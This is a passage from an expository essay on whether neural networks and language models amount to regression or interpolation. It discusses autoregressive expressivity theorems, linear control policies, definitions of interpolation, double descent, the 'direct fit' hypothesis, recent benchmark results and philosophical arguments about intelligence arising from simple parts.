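In Malach's theorem, only the scores are linear. Choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, as Malach points out. If the predictor passed on its scores instead of a chosen token, the whole chain would reduce to one weighted sum, which can't compute XOR. A critic can therefore fairly object to the slogan that linear regression can compute anything. But a chatbot performs the same nonlinear step for every token it writes, so the critic can't then ignore that step and call language models "just" regression.

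The theorem also gives the predictor separate weights for every step. A chain of 1,000 tokens uses 1,000 different linear rules, so it resembles a deep network more than a loop. Real language models use the same weights at every step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single linear threshold rule, reused at every step, can still reproduce any threshold circuit, but the number of steps in its construction grows exponentially with the number of layers in the circuit. A circuit with 100 gates in 10 layers would take more than 10²⁰ steps.

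Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) removed this obstacle in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. Their predictor is a single unit, such as a threshold or a rectifier, that runs repeatedly with fixed weights. The difficulty is that each weight belongs to a distance, such as "three tokens back", and not to a particular token. Suppose a circuit's gates produce their values at steps 1, 2 and 3. The connections from the first gate to the second and from the second to the third both span one step, so they have to share a weight, although the circuit may need two different ones.

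The solution is to leave gaps between the steps at which gates produce their values, and have the unit output 0 during the gaps. If four gates produce their values at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, the six distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so every connection gets its own weight. Mathematicians call a set of numbers whose pairwise distances all differ a Sidon set. A Sidon set for s gates needs to span only about s² steps, so 100 gates take on the order of 10,000 steps, whatever the number of layers. The input also needs some padding, which is the same for all circuits of a given size. So one unit with fixed weights can reproduce any efficient calculation of a Turing machine on inputs of a given length.

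The single neuron needs roughly as many weights as a fully connected circuit has connections, so the construction doesn't compress the circuit. Joshi and colleagues explain that its memory is also limited, because a threshold rule with d weights responds only to the last d tokens. When the tokens are 0s and 1s, it can't carry out a calculation that needs more than d bits of memory, whereas a short computer program can use far more memory than its own length. To match this, Joshi and colleagues design a different predictor that can retrieve information from anywhere in the text, and find that attention is a natural way to build it.

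The most demanding assumption in Malach's proof is that the training texts record the target calculation completely, gate by gate. Magen and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist (the cryptographic assumption behind secure ciphers), no efficient algorithm can learn even a predictor as simple as a repeated linear threshold rule from inputs and final answers alone. Leaving out the steps can also increase the number of examples needed. Joshi and colleagues show that for some types of predictor, this number has to grow in proportion to the length of the chain when the data contain only final answers, but at most with the logarithm of the length when they contain the steps. According to Magen and colleagues, later work, including *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), has obtained limits that don't depend on the length.

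An experiment by Magen and colleagues gives an idea of how much the records contribute. They trained an ordinary network with four hidden layers on 45,000 small photographs in ten categories, and it classified 72.2% of new photographs correctly. Then they recorded the output of every unit in this network for 4,000 images and trained a single repeated rectifier on the records. The rectifier classified 72.1% of new photographs correctly and gave the same answer as the network on 99.5% of test images. Training it took about five minutes, but the ordinary network had already learned which features to use, and the rectifier only had to copy them.

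Malach concludes that if some computer program could achieve general intelligence, then in principle a simple next-token predictor could too, given suitable data. This is a good argument against the view that repeating a simple step can only give simple results. A network that runs once is like an abacus, but a rule that repeatedly moves the beads based on their current positions can be a computer. The conclusion is less helpful as advice on how to build such a system, because anyone who could record every step of an intelligent program as training data would already have the program.

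Real training data lie between bare answers and complete records. People who write out a solution skip steps that seem obvious to them, and a skipped step may be too hard for a simple predictor. Developers also train models on solutions written by stronger models. Reinforcement learning could help where worked solutions are scarce. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) uses Malach's linear model to analyse what this later stage of training adds.

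### Feeding actions back through the world

A loop can also run through a system's surroundings. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave a well-known example in his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. An ant's path across a beach is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant may only be heading for its nest and turning aside whenever something is in the way. The twists come from the pebbles and ridges on the beach, and on flat sand the same ant would walk in a nearly straight line.

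Simon thought that human thinking is also fairly simple, and that people's behaviour looks complex mainly because their environment is complex. To defend this, he counted a person's memories as part of the environment. That makes the claim much weaker than it sounds, since most people would count what someone has learned as part of their intelligence.

*Vehicles* (1984), by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, is a book of thought experiments about small carts. One cart has two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels at the back, and each sensor sets the speed of one wheel. Suppose a lamp is ahead to the left, so the left sensor reads 5 and the right sensor reads 3. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the cart swerves right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, and the cart swerves left and speeds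 up until it hits the lamp.

Braitenberg called the first cart a coward and the second aggressive. In another design, light slows the wheels. Suppose each wheel's speed is 10 minus the reading on its own side. With readings of 5 on the left and 3 on the right, the left wheel runs at 5 and the right at 7, so the cart turns towards the lamp and slows as it approaches. Someone who saw only the movements would probably guess a more elaborate mechanism than two wires. Braitenberg concluded that it is easier to invent a machine that behaves in a certain way than to work out a machine's mechanism from its behaviour.

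The wiring in all three carts is linear, but the brightness at each sensor depends nonlinearly on the cart's distance and angle from the lamp. The crossed cart's behaviour is adaptive to a degree, since it will reach the lamp from many starting points and will follow the lamp if someone moves it. But if a glass wall blocks its way, the cart pushes against the glass. Unlike the courier who found the bridge closed, it can't take another route.

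### Walking with a linear rule

Computer simulations allow a harder test of what a linear rule can do in a complicated world. Reinforcement learning researchers have often used simulated bodies in a physics program called MuJoCo. The bodies range from a simple swimmer to a humanoid, and the task is to move forward. At each moment, a rule called a policy receives the positions and speeds of the joints and sets the force at each joint. Researchers had mostly used neural networks as policies.

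In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues replaced the network with a linear policy, in which each force is a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant. Mania and colleagues then found even better linear policies with a very basic training method. Their program starts with all weights at 0, picks a random change, tries both the change and its opposite in the simulator, and moves the weights towards whichever scored higher.

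| Body | Linear policy (Rajeswaran and colleagues) | Neural network (earlier results they cite) | Best linear policy (Mania and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

The linear policies in the first column come close to the networks on most bodies and beat them on the swimmer. The last column gives the best result over many training settings, so it isn't directly comparable. A newer method for training networks scored about 11,500 points on the HalfCheetah after ten million simulated time steps, far more than the linear policy's 5,024. Still, the results show that these movements don't require a complicated controller.

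The scores overstate how well the bodies walk. The humanoid earns 5 points for every time step in which it doesn't fall over, so it can collect nearly 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues found that their linear policies tended to learn to stand still, and they had to leave this bonus out during training to get any walking. Across 100 training runs with different random numbers, the humanoid acquired many gaits, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirl. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which discusses the same experiments, suggests that the benchmarks are more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than about learning a sensible way to walk.

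Nobody can say what percentage of the walking is due to the policy and what percentage to the body and the ground, but changing one at a time is informative. With the same body and ground, different weights lead to standing, hopping or walking backwards, so the body and ground don't determine the behaviour by themselves. The weights don't contain a description of a stride either. A stride is a rhythm of feet striking and leaving the ground, but the policy has no clock or memory. The rhythm arises because each force moves the body, the ground pushes back, and the new position leads to a new force. Contact with the ground is also a strong nonlinearity, much like a threshold, since a foot is either touching the ground or not.

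The policies had learned little about walking in general. In the standard tasks, every run starts from nearly the same position. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small push could make the walker fall and that it couldn't get back up. When they changed the swimmer's heading, it couldn't turn back. Behaviour like this is complex but hardly adaptive. The pebbles on Simon's beach can make an ant's path complicated, but the ant gets home only because it corrects its course after each detour.

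The fragility came partly from the training. Rajeswaran and colleagues designed harder versions of the tasks, in which the walker sometimes started flat on the ground and the swimmer faced in random directions. After training on these, even the linear policy could get the walker up and move it forward, though with a less efficient gait. A policy that took weighted sums of 500 fixed, nonlinear features of the measurements did best, ahead of a neural network.

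## Interpolation: three meanings and how far it reaches

The simulated walkers coped with positions like those in their training and fell over in others. Many critics believe that every neural network is similarly limited, and can interpolate between known examples but can't go beyond them. Testing this requires a definition of "between". Researchers use at least three, and the same network can count as interpolating under one but not another.

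Suppose a courier serves addresses on a circular road of radius 1 km around a lake. A network takes an address's two map coordinates and predicts the delivery price. It was trained on 12 addresses spaced evenly around the road and must now predict the price for a new address on the road, halfway between two of them.

- Exact fit: a model interpolates if it reproduces every training example without error. If the network gets all 12 known prices right, it interpolates, whatever price it gives for the new address.
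- Convex hull: a model interpolates if the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Here the hull is a 12-sided polygon. The road bulges outwards between the corners, so the new address is 34 metres outside the hull and the network extrapolates.
- Data surface: a model interpolates if the new input lies on the curve or surface near which the data are concentrated, with known examples around it. The new address is on the road and has a known address about 260 metres away on either side, so the network interpolates.

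A delivery to a boat in the middle of the lake would count as interpolation by the hull definition, because the boat is inside the polygon, but as extrapolation by the surface definition, because the boat is 1 km from every known address.

### Exact fit and double descent

Statistics textbooks traditionally warn against fitting data exactly. Real data contain errors, and a model that reproduces every data point has learned the errors too. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes a textbook that says such fits are "unlikely to predict future data well at all". Yet neural networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict well. In an experiment the paper describes, image classifiers fitted every training label, including many deliberately wrong ones, and still did respectably on new images.

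As a model gains parameters, its error on new examples first falls, then rises to a peak, then falls again, an odd pattern called double descent. The peak comes roughly where the model has as many parameters as training examples and can only just fit them all. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates double descent in an 18-layer image network and in a linear model, and points out that researchers had described it three decades before it became famous in 2019.

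A small linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the right price of a delivery is 1 euro per km plus 1 euro per kg, and a model has two past deliveries to learn from. One went 1 km with 1 kg and cost 2 euros. The other went 1 km with 1.1 kg and should have cost 2.10 euros, but the courier charged 2.30 by mistake. A linear model with two weights and no constant can fit both prices in only one way:

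price = −1 × km + 3 × kg.

For 1 km and 2 kg, this formula gives 5 euros instead of 3. Because the two deliveries were so alike, fitting a 20-cent mistake required extreme weights in the formula.

Now add a third input that has nothing to do with the right price: 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. It rained only during the second delivery. Infinitely many formulas now fit both prices exactly. The one with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution, is approximately

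price = 0.99 × km + 1.01 × kg + 0.20 × rain.

This formula also reproduces the mistaken price of 2.30 euros, but for 1 km and 2 kg it predicts 3.01 euros on a dry day and 3.21 on a wet one, so the mistake now does little harm. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that gradient descent finds this solution by default if the weights start at or near 0.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) prove in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that double descent occurs in ordinary least squares. With more inputs, the minimum-norm solution can spread over more weights and keep each one small, so errors in the data affect its predictions less. But a solution based on 100 examples can use only 100 directions in the space of inputs, so it misses more of the true rule as the number of inputs grows.

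Which effect is larger depends on the data. If the inputs are unrelated and equally variable, and the model includes every relevant one, the best model has fewer parameters than examples. A huge model then does no better than one that ignores the inputs. If the inputs are all noisy readings of a few hidden quantities, adding inputs can keep reducing the error, however many the model already has. Double descent therefore gives no general reason to expect bigger models to be better.

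*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) argues that the second descent partly reflects how people count parameters. It reanalyses a well-known linear regression experiment from 2019 and finds that each new parameter made the model more flexible only until the error peaked. After that, flexibility stayed the same, and further parameters only improved the set of features the model used. When the two changes are plotted separately, error follows the traditional U-shaped curve as flexibility increases and falls steadily as the features improve.

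Bartlett and colleagues work out when an exact fit to noisy data is harmless, or "benign". The inputs must vary in many directions that hardly matter for prediction, like the rain in the example, because the model can hide the errors there. Let n be the number of examples and k the number of important directions, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the inputs in the remaining directions. The effective number of unimportant directions is

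R = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

which is simply their number if the variances are all equal. Leaving out constant factors, the harm done by the errors is proportional to k/n + n/R. With 100 examples and 5 important directions, this is 0.06 if there are 10,000 equally unimportant directions, but 0.55 if there are only 200. (A separate condition keeps the total variance small compared with n, so that the model doesn't lose too much of the true rule.)

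These conditions are demanding. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that if the true relationship isn't linear, the minimum-norm solution generally doesn't approach the best possible predictions, even as the amount of data grows.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) points out that every exact fit stores the errors in its training data, but fits differ in how much those errors affect predictions for new inputs. Both of the courier's formulas store the 20-cent mistake. It causes a 2-euro error on another delivery with the first formula, and a 1-cent error with the second if the weather is dry.

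An exact fit therefore doesn't prove that a network has merely memorised its data. Because double descent also occurs in linear regression, it isn't evidence that networks go beyond regression. Language models don't reproduce all of their training text. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) discusses attacks that extract passages from a model word for word, and describes such memorisation as real but "vanishingly rare" compared with the rest of what the models do.

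### Why new images are almost always outside the hull

A point x is in the convex hull of the training inputs x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = a₁x₁ + … + a_N x_N,

where none of the weights a₁, …, a_N is negative and they add up to 1. With one input, the hull is just the range from the smallest training value to the largest. The courier who knows the prices for 1, 2 and 3 km interpolates at 2.5 km and extrapolates at 4 km.

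With many inputs, a new point is nearly always extreme in some way. Given 1,000 examples of a single measurement, the chance that the next one is larger or smaller than all of them is 2 in 1,001. With 784 independent measurements, the chance that a new example stays within the known range on every one is only about 21%. The chance that it lies in the hull is even lower, because a point in the hull must also stay within the known range for every weighted sum of the measurements.

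Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a theorem from 1988 to show how quickly the number of training points needed for interpolation grows with dimension. Suppose the data are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d increases, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N training points approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and 0 if N is below it. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion training points.

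Real images aren't spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They cut out the middle of each image or shrank it, then measured what share of the test images lay in the hull of the training images. That share fell exponentially as the number of pixel values grew, and was negligible long before the images reached full size.

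A network may interpolate between the features it has learned rather than between pixels. A test of this used 10, 20 or 30 features chosen at random from the 512 in a trained image network. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull.

| Data set | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
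| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With all 512 features, practically no test image would be inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models almost always extrapolate, and that whether a new example falls inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will get it right.

The result about the convex hull is correct, but it gives defenders of neural networks little support. Changing every pixel of a training photograph by a tiny random amount produces a copy that is almost certainly outside the hull, yet recognising that copy takes no special ability. Critics who say that networks can't extrapolate mean something harder than recognising such a copy.

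### Data near a surface

An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 values that can vary independently, but most combinations of them look like static. Images of handwritten digits vary mainly in a few respects, such as slant and thickness. According to the manifold hypothesis, many kinds of natural data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, just as the courier's addresses lie along a one-dimensional road in a two-dimensional landscape.

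Balestriero and colleagues considered this possibility and found that new points are no more likely to fall in the hull when the data has few dimensions of its own. The likelihood depends on the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the data. The circular road is one-dimensional, but the smallest flat space that contains it is a two-dimensional plane, and a curve can wind through 100 dimensions.

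The reply is that the hull is then the wrong thing to measure. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, trained several networks on MNIST and CIFAR and examined the last hidden layer, which had 128 units. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the 128 values into a few numbers and reconstructs them. When he fed the reconstructed values to the rest of the original network, it classified images as well as before, even with only 4 or 8 numbers kept. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull of the training images. The more accurate the original network, the fewer numbers the autoencoder needed.

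The share of images inside the hull isn't very informative by itself, since tens of thousands of points in 4 dimensions will enclose nearly everything. The more interesting result is how few dimensions were enough. Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether being inside the hull matters, using 16 dimensions so that he could compare the roughly half of test images inside the hull with those outside. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify a test image correctly, and being inside the hull added little reliable information. He takes this as typical of interpolation, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests, because people also find a digit easier to read when it looks like digits they have seen before.

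His results support a view that the AI researcher François Chollet has held for years. According to Freeborn, Chollet thinks the relevant kind of interpolation takes place on the data surface. The network unfolds this surface until it is nearly flat, so averaging between neighbouring examples gives good answers. Chollet uses the term "local generalization" to mean that a network's reliability fades gradually with distance from its examples.

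Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right. Most predictions made by deep networks are extrapolation by the hull definition and close to interpolation by the surface definition, and networks are probably poor at going beyond the surface. This settles most of the verbal dispute, but we still have to find out where the surface is for a given network.

An experiment by the psychologist Gary Marcus, which Freeborn describes, shows why this is difficult. Marcus trained a small network to output whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It handled new even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. As a quantity, 7 lies between 6 and 8. But if the network receives numbers as binary digits, every even number ends in 0, so the last digit, which distinguishes 7 from both 6 and 8, never varied in training.

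Whether a new case lies "between" known cases therefore depends on how the network represents its inputs, and training can change that representation. For example, the hidden units of the staircase-light network give identical values to two settings that are opposite corners of a square. A network that interpolates between good enough features might be able to do anything. If critics can count a new case as on the surface whenever the network succeeds and off it whenever the network fails, "networks only interpolate" is no longer a claim about what networks can do. Testing the claim requires specifying which cases are on the surface before the experiment.

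### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, agree with critics that neural networks interpolate without learning the rules behind their data. They reject the critics' conclusion, however, and propose that brains mostly do this too. A direct-fit model adjusts a very large number of parameters to a very large number of examples, much as evolution shaped wings without any knowledge of aerodynamics. The brain has enough parameters for direct fitting. By their figures, a cubic millimetre of cortex holds about 50,000 neurons with about 6,000 adjustable connections each, or 300 million parameters.

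In their main demonstration, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units, about 180,600 weights, on 10,000 points of a sine wave between −5 and 5. Then they tested it on 10,000 new points between −15 and 15. From −5 to 5, the network predicted the wave as well as the sine formula. Outside that range, its predictions bore little resemblance to the wave. A second type of network, which reads a sequence step by step, learned to continue waves of 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second. It could also continue waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second, which they had left out of its training, but it failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

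The range from −5 to 5 contains only about one and a half cycles of the wave, and nothing in those points guarantees that the pattern continues, so this result does not show that the network understood little. Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with another experiment, in which they kept the sine wave between −5 and 5 but replaced it outside that range with a randomly generated irregular curve. Someone who had inferred the sine formula from the middle would be badly wrong everywhere else. The same network, trained on 30,000 points from the whole range, predicted new points well throughout.

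Their general argument is that extrapolation matters less as the training data cover more of the world. They list five requirements for this to work:

1. The world must have a stable structure. If people swapped facial features from day to day, past experience wouldn't help anyone to recognise them.
2. The examples must be dense and varied. A system that has seen faces only from the front will do badly with profiles.
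3. The model needs a high-dimensional space to encode what it learns, which in practice means millions of adjustable parameters.
4. Training must pursue a useful objective. A network can learn to sort faces by the length of their eyelashes, but telling people apart is more useful.
5. Something must keep the model from swinging wildly between examples. Statisticians call this regularization, and the preference for small weights in the courier's price formula is one form of it.

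Hasson and colleagues' best example of a system that meets these requirements is FaceNet, a face recognition network from 2015. It converts an image with 145,200 pixel values into 128 numbers, and it learned to do this from 200 million images of 8 million people. It could then recognise people who weren't in its training data, with an accuracy of 95% to 99% on common tests. Hasson and colleagues argue that the same network would do poorly on East Asian faces if it had trained only on Western ones, much as people tend to be worse at recognising faces of an ethnicity they rarely see. They also predict that training on about 5,000 people, roughly the number an adult knows by sight, would make it perform more like a human.

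Much of the argument depends on the training data being "dense". Even in FaceNet's 128-dimensional space, if faces filled a ball evenly, a new face would need about 10^17 training images around it to have a good chance of being in their convex hull. FaceNet had 2 × 10^8. Direct fit therefore works only if faces lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions, which is plausible because all faces have the same basic layout.

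Direct fit is less plausible for language. Most long sentences are new, as DeLong's estimate implies, so no training set can cover them densely, though it can cover words and common constructions. Compositional sparsity suggests a solution, since a network might learn each small part from many examples and combine the parts in new ways. But a system that did this would have learned something much like rules, which direct fit was supposed to make unnecessary.

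Hasson and colleagues admit that their account doesn't yet explain all of human thought. People can work out rules, develop mathematics and cope with qualitatively new situations, which direct-fit models seem unable to do. In 2020 they wrote that artificial networks "fail miserably" when a task requires generalization across contexts. They call direct fit a starting point for understanding higher thought, and say nobody knows how far such thought goes beyond fast, automatic processes like recognising a face.

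Research on animals gives some support to both sides. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* concludes from simulations that direct fit is a viable strategy for learning to see. This shows that a chick could learn this way, but not that it does.

*Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* is harder to reconcile with direct fit. In its experiments, rats and people had to discover which rule linked several cues to the correct action. Both species tried one possible rule after another instead of learning the right action for each combination of cues separately. Their performance improved suddenly, and experience with earlier rules helped them learn new ones. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, contained traces of the rules they were trying. Hasson and colleagues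 could accept this result for people, since they already make an exception for higher thought. The result for rats is a bigger problem, because Hasson and colleagues describe the ability to extract explicit knowledge as uniquely human. They could still answer that direct fit is how a brain acquires the habit of testing rules.

### Testing present systems on new problems

The claim that the language models of 2026 only interpolate is false under the exact-fit definition, because they don't reproduce all their training text. It is almost certainly false under the hull definition too, because they represent text with far more than 100 dimensions. The serious version of the claim is that they fail on problems unlike those in their training data.

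This is easiest to test when the researcher controls the training data. Malach's multiplication network can't have looked up its answers, because he tested it on problems from the quarter he had left out of training. However, if he chose the pairs of numbers at random, then for more than 99% of the test problems, the training set included a problem with one number the same and the other differing by 1. The result shows that the network could fill gaps between training examples, but not that it could multiply five-digit numbers.

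Other tests change the length of a problem or combine familiar parts in a new way. Bonnasse-Gahot lists several from 2018 and 2019 to support the view that networks extrapolate badly. In one, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out simple written commands. A network that had learned "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" often failed on "jump twice". The researchers had written every training example, so they knew the network had never seen this combination. But these were small networks trained from scratch on one artificial task, so we can infer little from their failures about a chatbot trained on much of the internet.

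Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a commercial chatbot without knowing what its developers trained it on. If the chatbot solves a longer or newly combined problem, similar problems may have been in its training data. A failure is also hard to interpret, because one slip can spoil a long calculation even if the system has learned the correct rule, and a long problem can exceed the system's token limit. The pattern of errors helps explain a failure. Occasional slips make accuracy decline gradually as problems get longer, while a sudden collapse just beyond familiar lengths suggests that the system never had a general method.

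Another approach is to write problems that didn't exist when the system was trained. ARC-AGI-3, a test from Chollet's co-founded ARC Prize Foundation, places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules. In September 2026, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, software that connects every model to the test in the same way. The model scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view.

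These scores are strong evidence against the idea that such systems can only retrieve stored answers. They also count against Chollet's 2024 remark that language models are inadequate for tasks that require adapting to novelty, at least novelty of this kind. They don't show how different the environments were from anything in the training data. A developer who knows a test's format can train a model on thousands of similar games, so an unpublished game may be of a familiar type even if its details are new. The difference between the two scores also makes it hard to tell how much of the adaptation comes from the network and how much from the software around it.

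Unsolved mathematical problems avoid part of this difficulty, because their solutions can't be in the training data unless someone has published one that experts overlooked. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a set from the research organisation Epoch AI. Two correct solutions refute the claim that these systems can never produce a result that nobody had before. The 66 failures are weak evidence of a limit, since human mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either.

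Even a new proof may combine known techniques in a way that resembles earlier proofs, and a critic could call this interpolation within known mathematics. But much of what human mathematicians publish would then be interpolation too, and the critic could no longer use the word to distinguish their work from a machine's.

Freeborn suggests asking how much a system has compressed its data. A table of all products of two four-digit numbers has 81 million entries, while the school method of multiplication fits on a page and also works for longer numbers. In general, a model has found a real pattern if describing the model and its errors takes less space than listing the data, and if the model also works on new data from the same source. The second condition is needed because a system can compress its examples by relying on a coincidence, such as the background that usually appears behind a certain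 animal.

Compression comes in degrees, and a system can have it for some tasks but not others. Freeborn hypothesizes that deep networks often pick up real patterns, but as many locally reliable fragments rather than a few general principles. That would explain how a model can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one. He compares the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler. Brahe had accurate records of where Mars had been and could estimate positions between them, while Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Both could give good answers for the period of the records, so telling the two methods apart might require looking at the calculations.

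## The argument from simple parts and the limits of reductive explanation

A neural network consists of multiplications, additions and rectifiers, none of which resembles a thought. Briggs's comparison with an abacus relies on this. The usual reply is that a brain looks no more intelligent up close, since it is made of cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another.

### The composition argument

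Written out in steps, the reply is:

1. No single neuron, or other brain cell, is intelligent.
2. A brain consists of such cells and their interactions, and needs nothing else to be intelligent.
3. Some brains are intelligent.
4. Therefore, a thing can be intelligent even though none of its parts is.

The argument is valid, because if its premises are true, the human brain is intelligent even though none of its parts are. One such example is enough to refute the inference from "no part of this is intelligent" to "this is not intelligent".

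People who reject the argument usually reject premise 2. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that Descartes claimed no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it. He attributed this ability in humans to an immaterial soul, and few modern critics of neural networks would follow him. Premise 1 is safer, because although a real neuron is a living cell and far more complicated than a rectifier, nobody thinks it can plan a route.

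However, the conclusion gives no reason to think that any particular network is intelligent. A liver also consists of interacting, unintelligent cells, and it isn't intelligent. Having many neurons isn't enough either. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of the neurons in a human brain, yet a few people born without one have learned to walk, talk and hold down jobs. What the parts do together depends on how they are arranged, and the argument doesn't establish which arrangements produce intelligence.

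Briggs could therefore reply that a network's units are both simple and arranged in the wrong way. That would be a different argument from the one about the abacus, and he would have to explain what the right arrangement has that a network lacks.

### From model neurons to teams of agents

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts gave the idea a mathematical form in 1943. In their model, a neuron fires if enough of its exciting inputs are active and no inhibiting input is active. A neuron that needs two active inputs computes "and", one that needs only one computes "or", and an inhibiting input provides "not". Every rule of basic logic can be built from these three operations, so a network of model neurons can compute it. McCulloch and Pitts designed a small network to account for an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only briefly. The illusion depends on timing and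 on the connections between neurons, and no neuron in the network could produce it alone.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky applied the same idea to larger processes, which he called agents. A child's ability to build a tower of blocks might rely on one agent that chooses where to start, one that adds blocks and one that decides when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies in turn on agents that find a block, pick it up and put it down. Minsky kept dividing until each agent did something that needed no mind. He stressed that only very special arrangements of agents would be intelligent.

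The philosopher Daniel Dennett had used this strategy in the 1970s to answer an old objection to theories of the mind. If a theory explains seeing by an inner observer who looks at a picture, it must still explain how that observer sees. Dennett replied that a theory can include inner agents as long as each is less intelligent than the whole. A theorist can then replace each agent with a team of stupider ones, until the members do so little, such as answering yes or no, that a machine could take their place. The philosopher William Lycan added that "part" and "whole" are relative terms. A neuron is a simple part of a circuit, but it is also an organised whole made of molecules.

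Minsky, Dennett and Lycan go further than the composition argument, because they describe how intelligence could come from simple parts. This gives a strategy for explaining mental abilities, but to explain any one of them, someone still has to find which parts produce it and how they work together.

### Simple rules that can compute anything

Rule 110 is a good example of how much simple parts can do. It applies to a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1, and all the cells change at the same moment. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. In every other case it becomes 0. Starting from a single 1, with 0s on either side, the row develops like this:

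| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 |

Two of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons can apply the rule to a cell. One fires when all three cells are 1. The other fires when the cell or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the first neuron inhibits it. (A few more neurons have to delay some signals so that they arrive together.)

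Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that Rule 110 is universal. Given a suitable starting row and enough cells and time, it can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Small patterns travel sideways through the row at fixed speeds, and some change when they collide. Cook found starting rows in which these patterns stand for data and instructions, and their collisions run a very simple kind of program. Each step of the program deletes the first digit of a string of 0s and 1s and takes the next block of digits from a fixed, repeating list. If the deleted digit was 1, the program adds that block to the end of the string. For example, if the string starts as 10 and the blocks are 11 and 0, the string becomes 011, then 11, then 111. Cook showed that programs of this kind can imitate any Turing machine.

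Rule 110 shows that a system can behave in much more complicated ways than its parts do. There is no general shortcut for working out whether a given pattern will ever appear in its row of cells. Philosophers call a property weakly emergent if one can derive it only by working through what the parts do.

But being universal doesn't make the rule adaptive. A row of cells could calculate a new route for a courier who finds a bridge closed, but only if someone had written the whole program into the starting row. A random starting row would almost certainly not contain it. If someone flipped one cell halfway through the calculation, the patterns would probably collide in the wrong places and spoil the result, and the rule has no tendency to correct the error.

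Adaptive behaviour doesn't require universality either. Braitenberg's cart with crossed wires will follow a moving lamp, and it can't do arithmetic.

### The mill and the Chinese room

In 1714, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor walking around inside would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts, so he would have rejected premise 2.

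Leibniz had also designed a mechanical calculator that could multiply. A visitor walking through an enlarged version would see only turning wheels, and would have to work out which wheels stand for tens and how the machine carries digits. Failing to notice multiplication among the wheels wouldn't be evidence that the machine can't multiply. The mill argument is harder to answer when it is about consciousness, because a complete account of what every part does seems to leave out what a perception feels like. That difficulty applies equally to brains, and it has no bearing on how a machine will behave.

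In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese takes the place of a computer. The person sits in a room, looks up incoming Chinese characters in a rulebook and sends out the characters that the rules prescribe. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle inferred that running a program is never enough for understanding.

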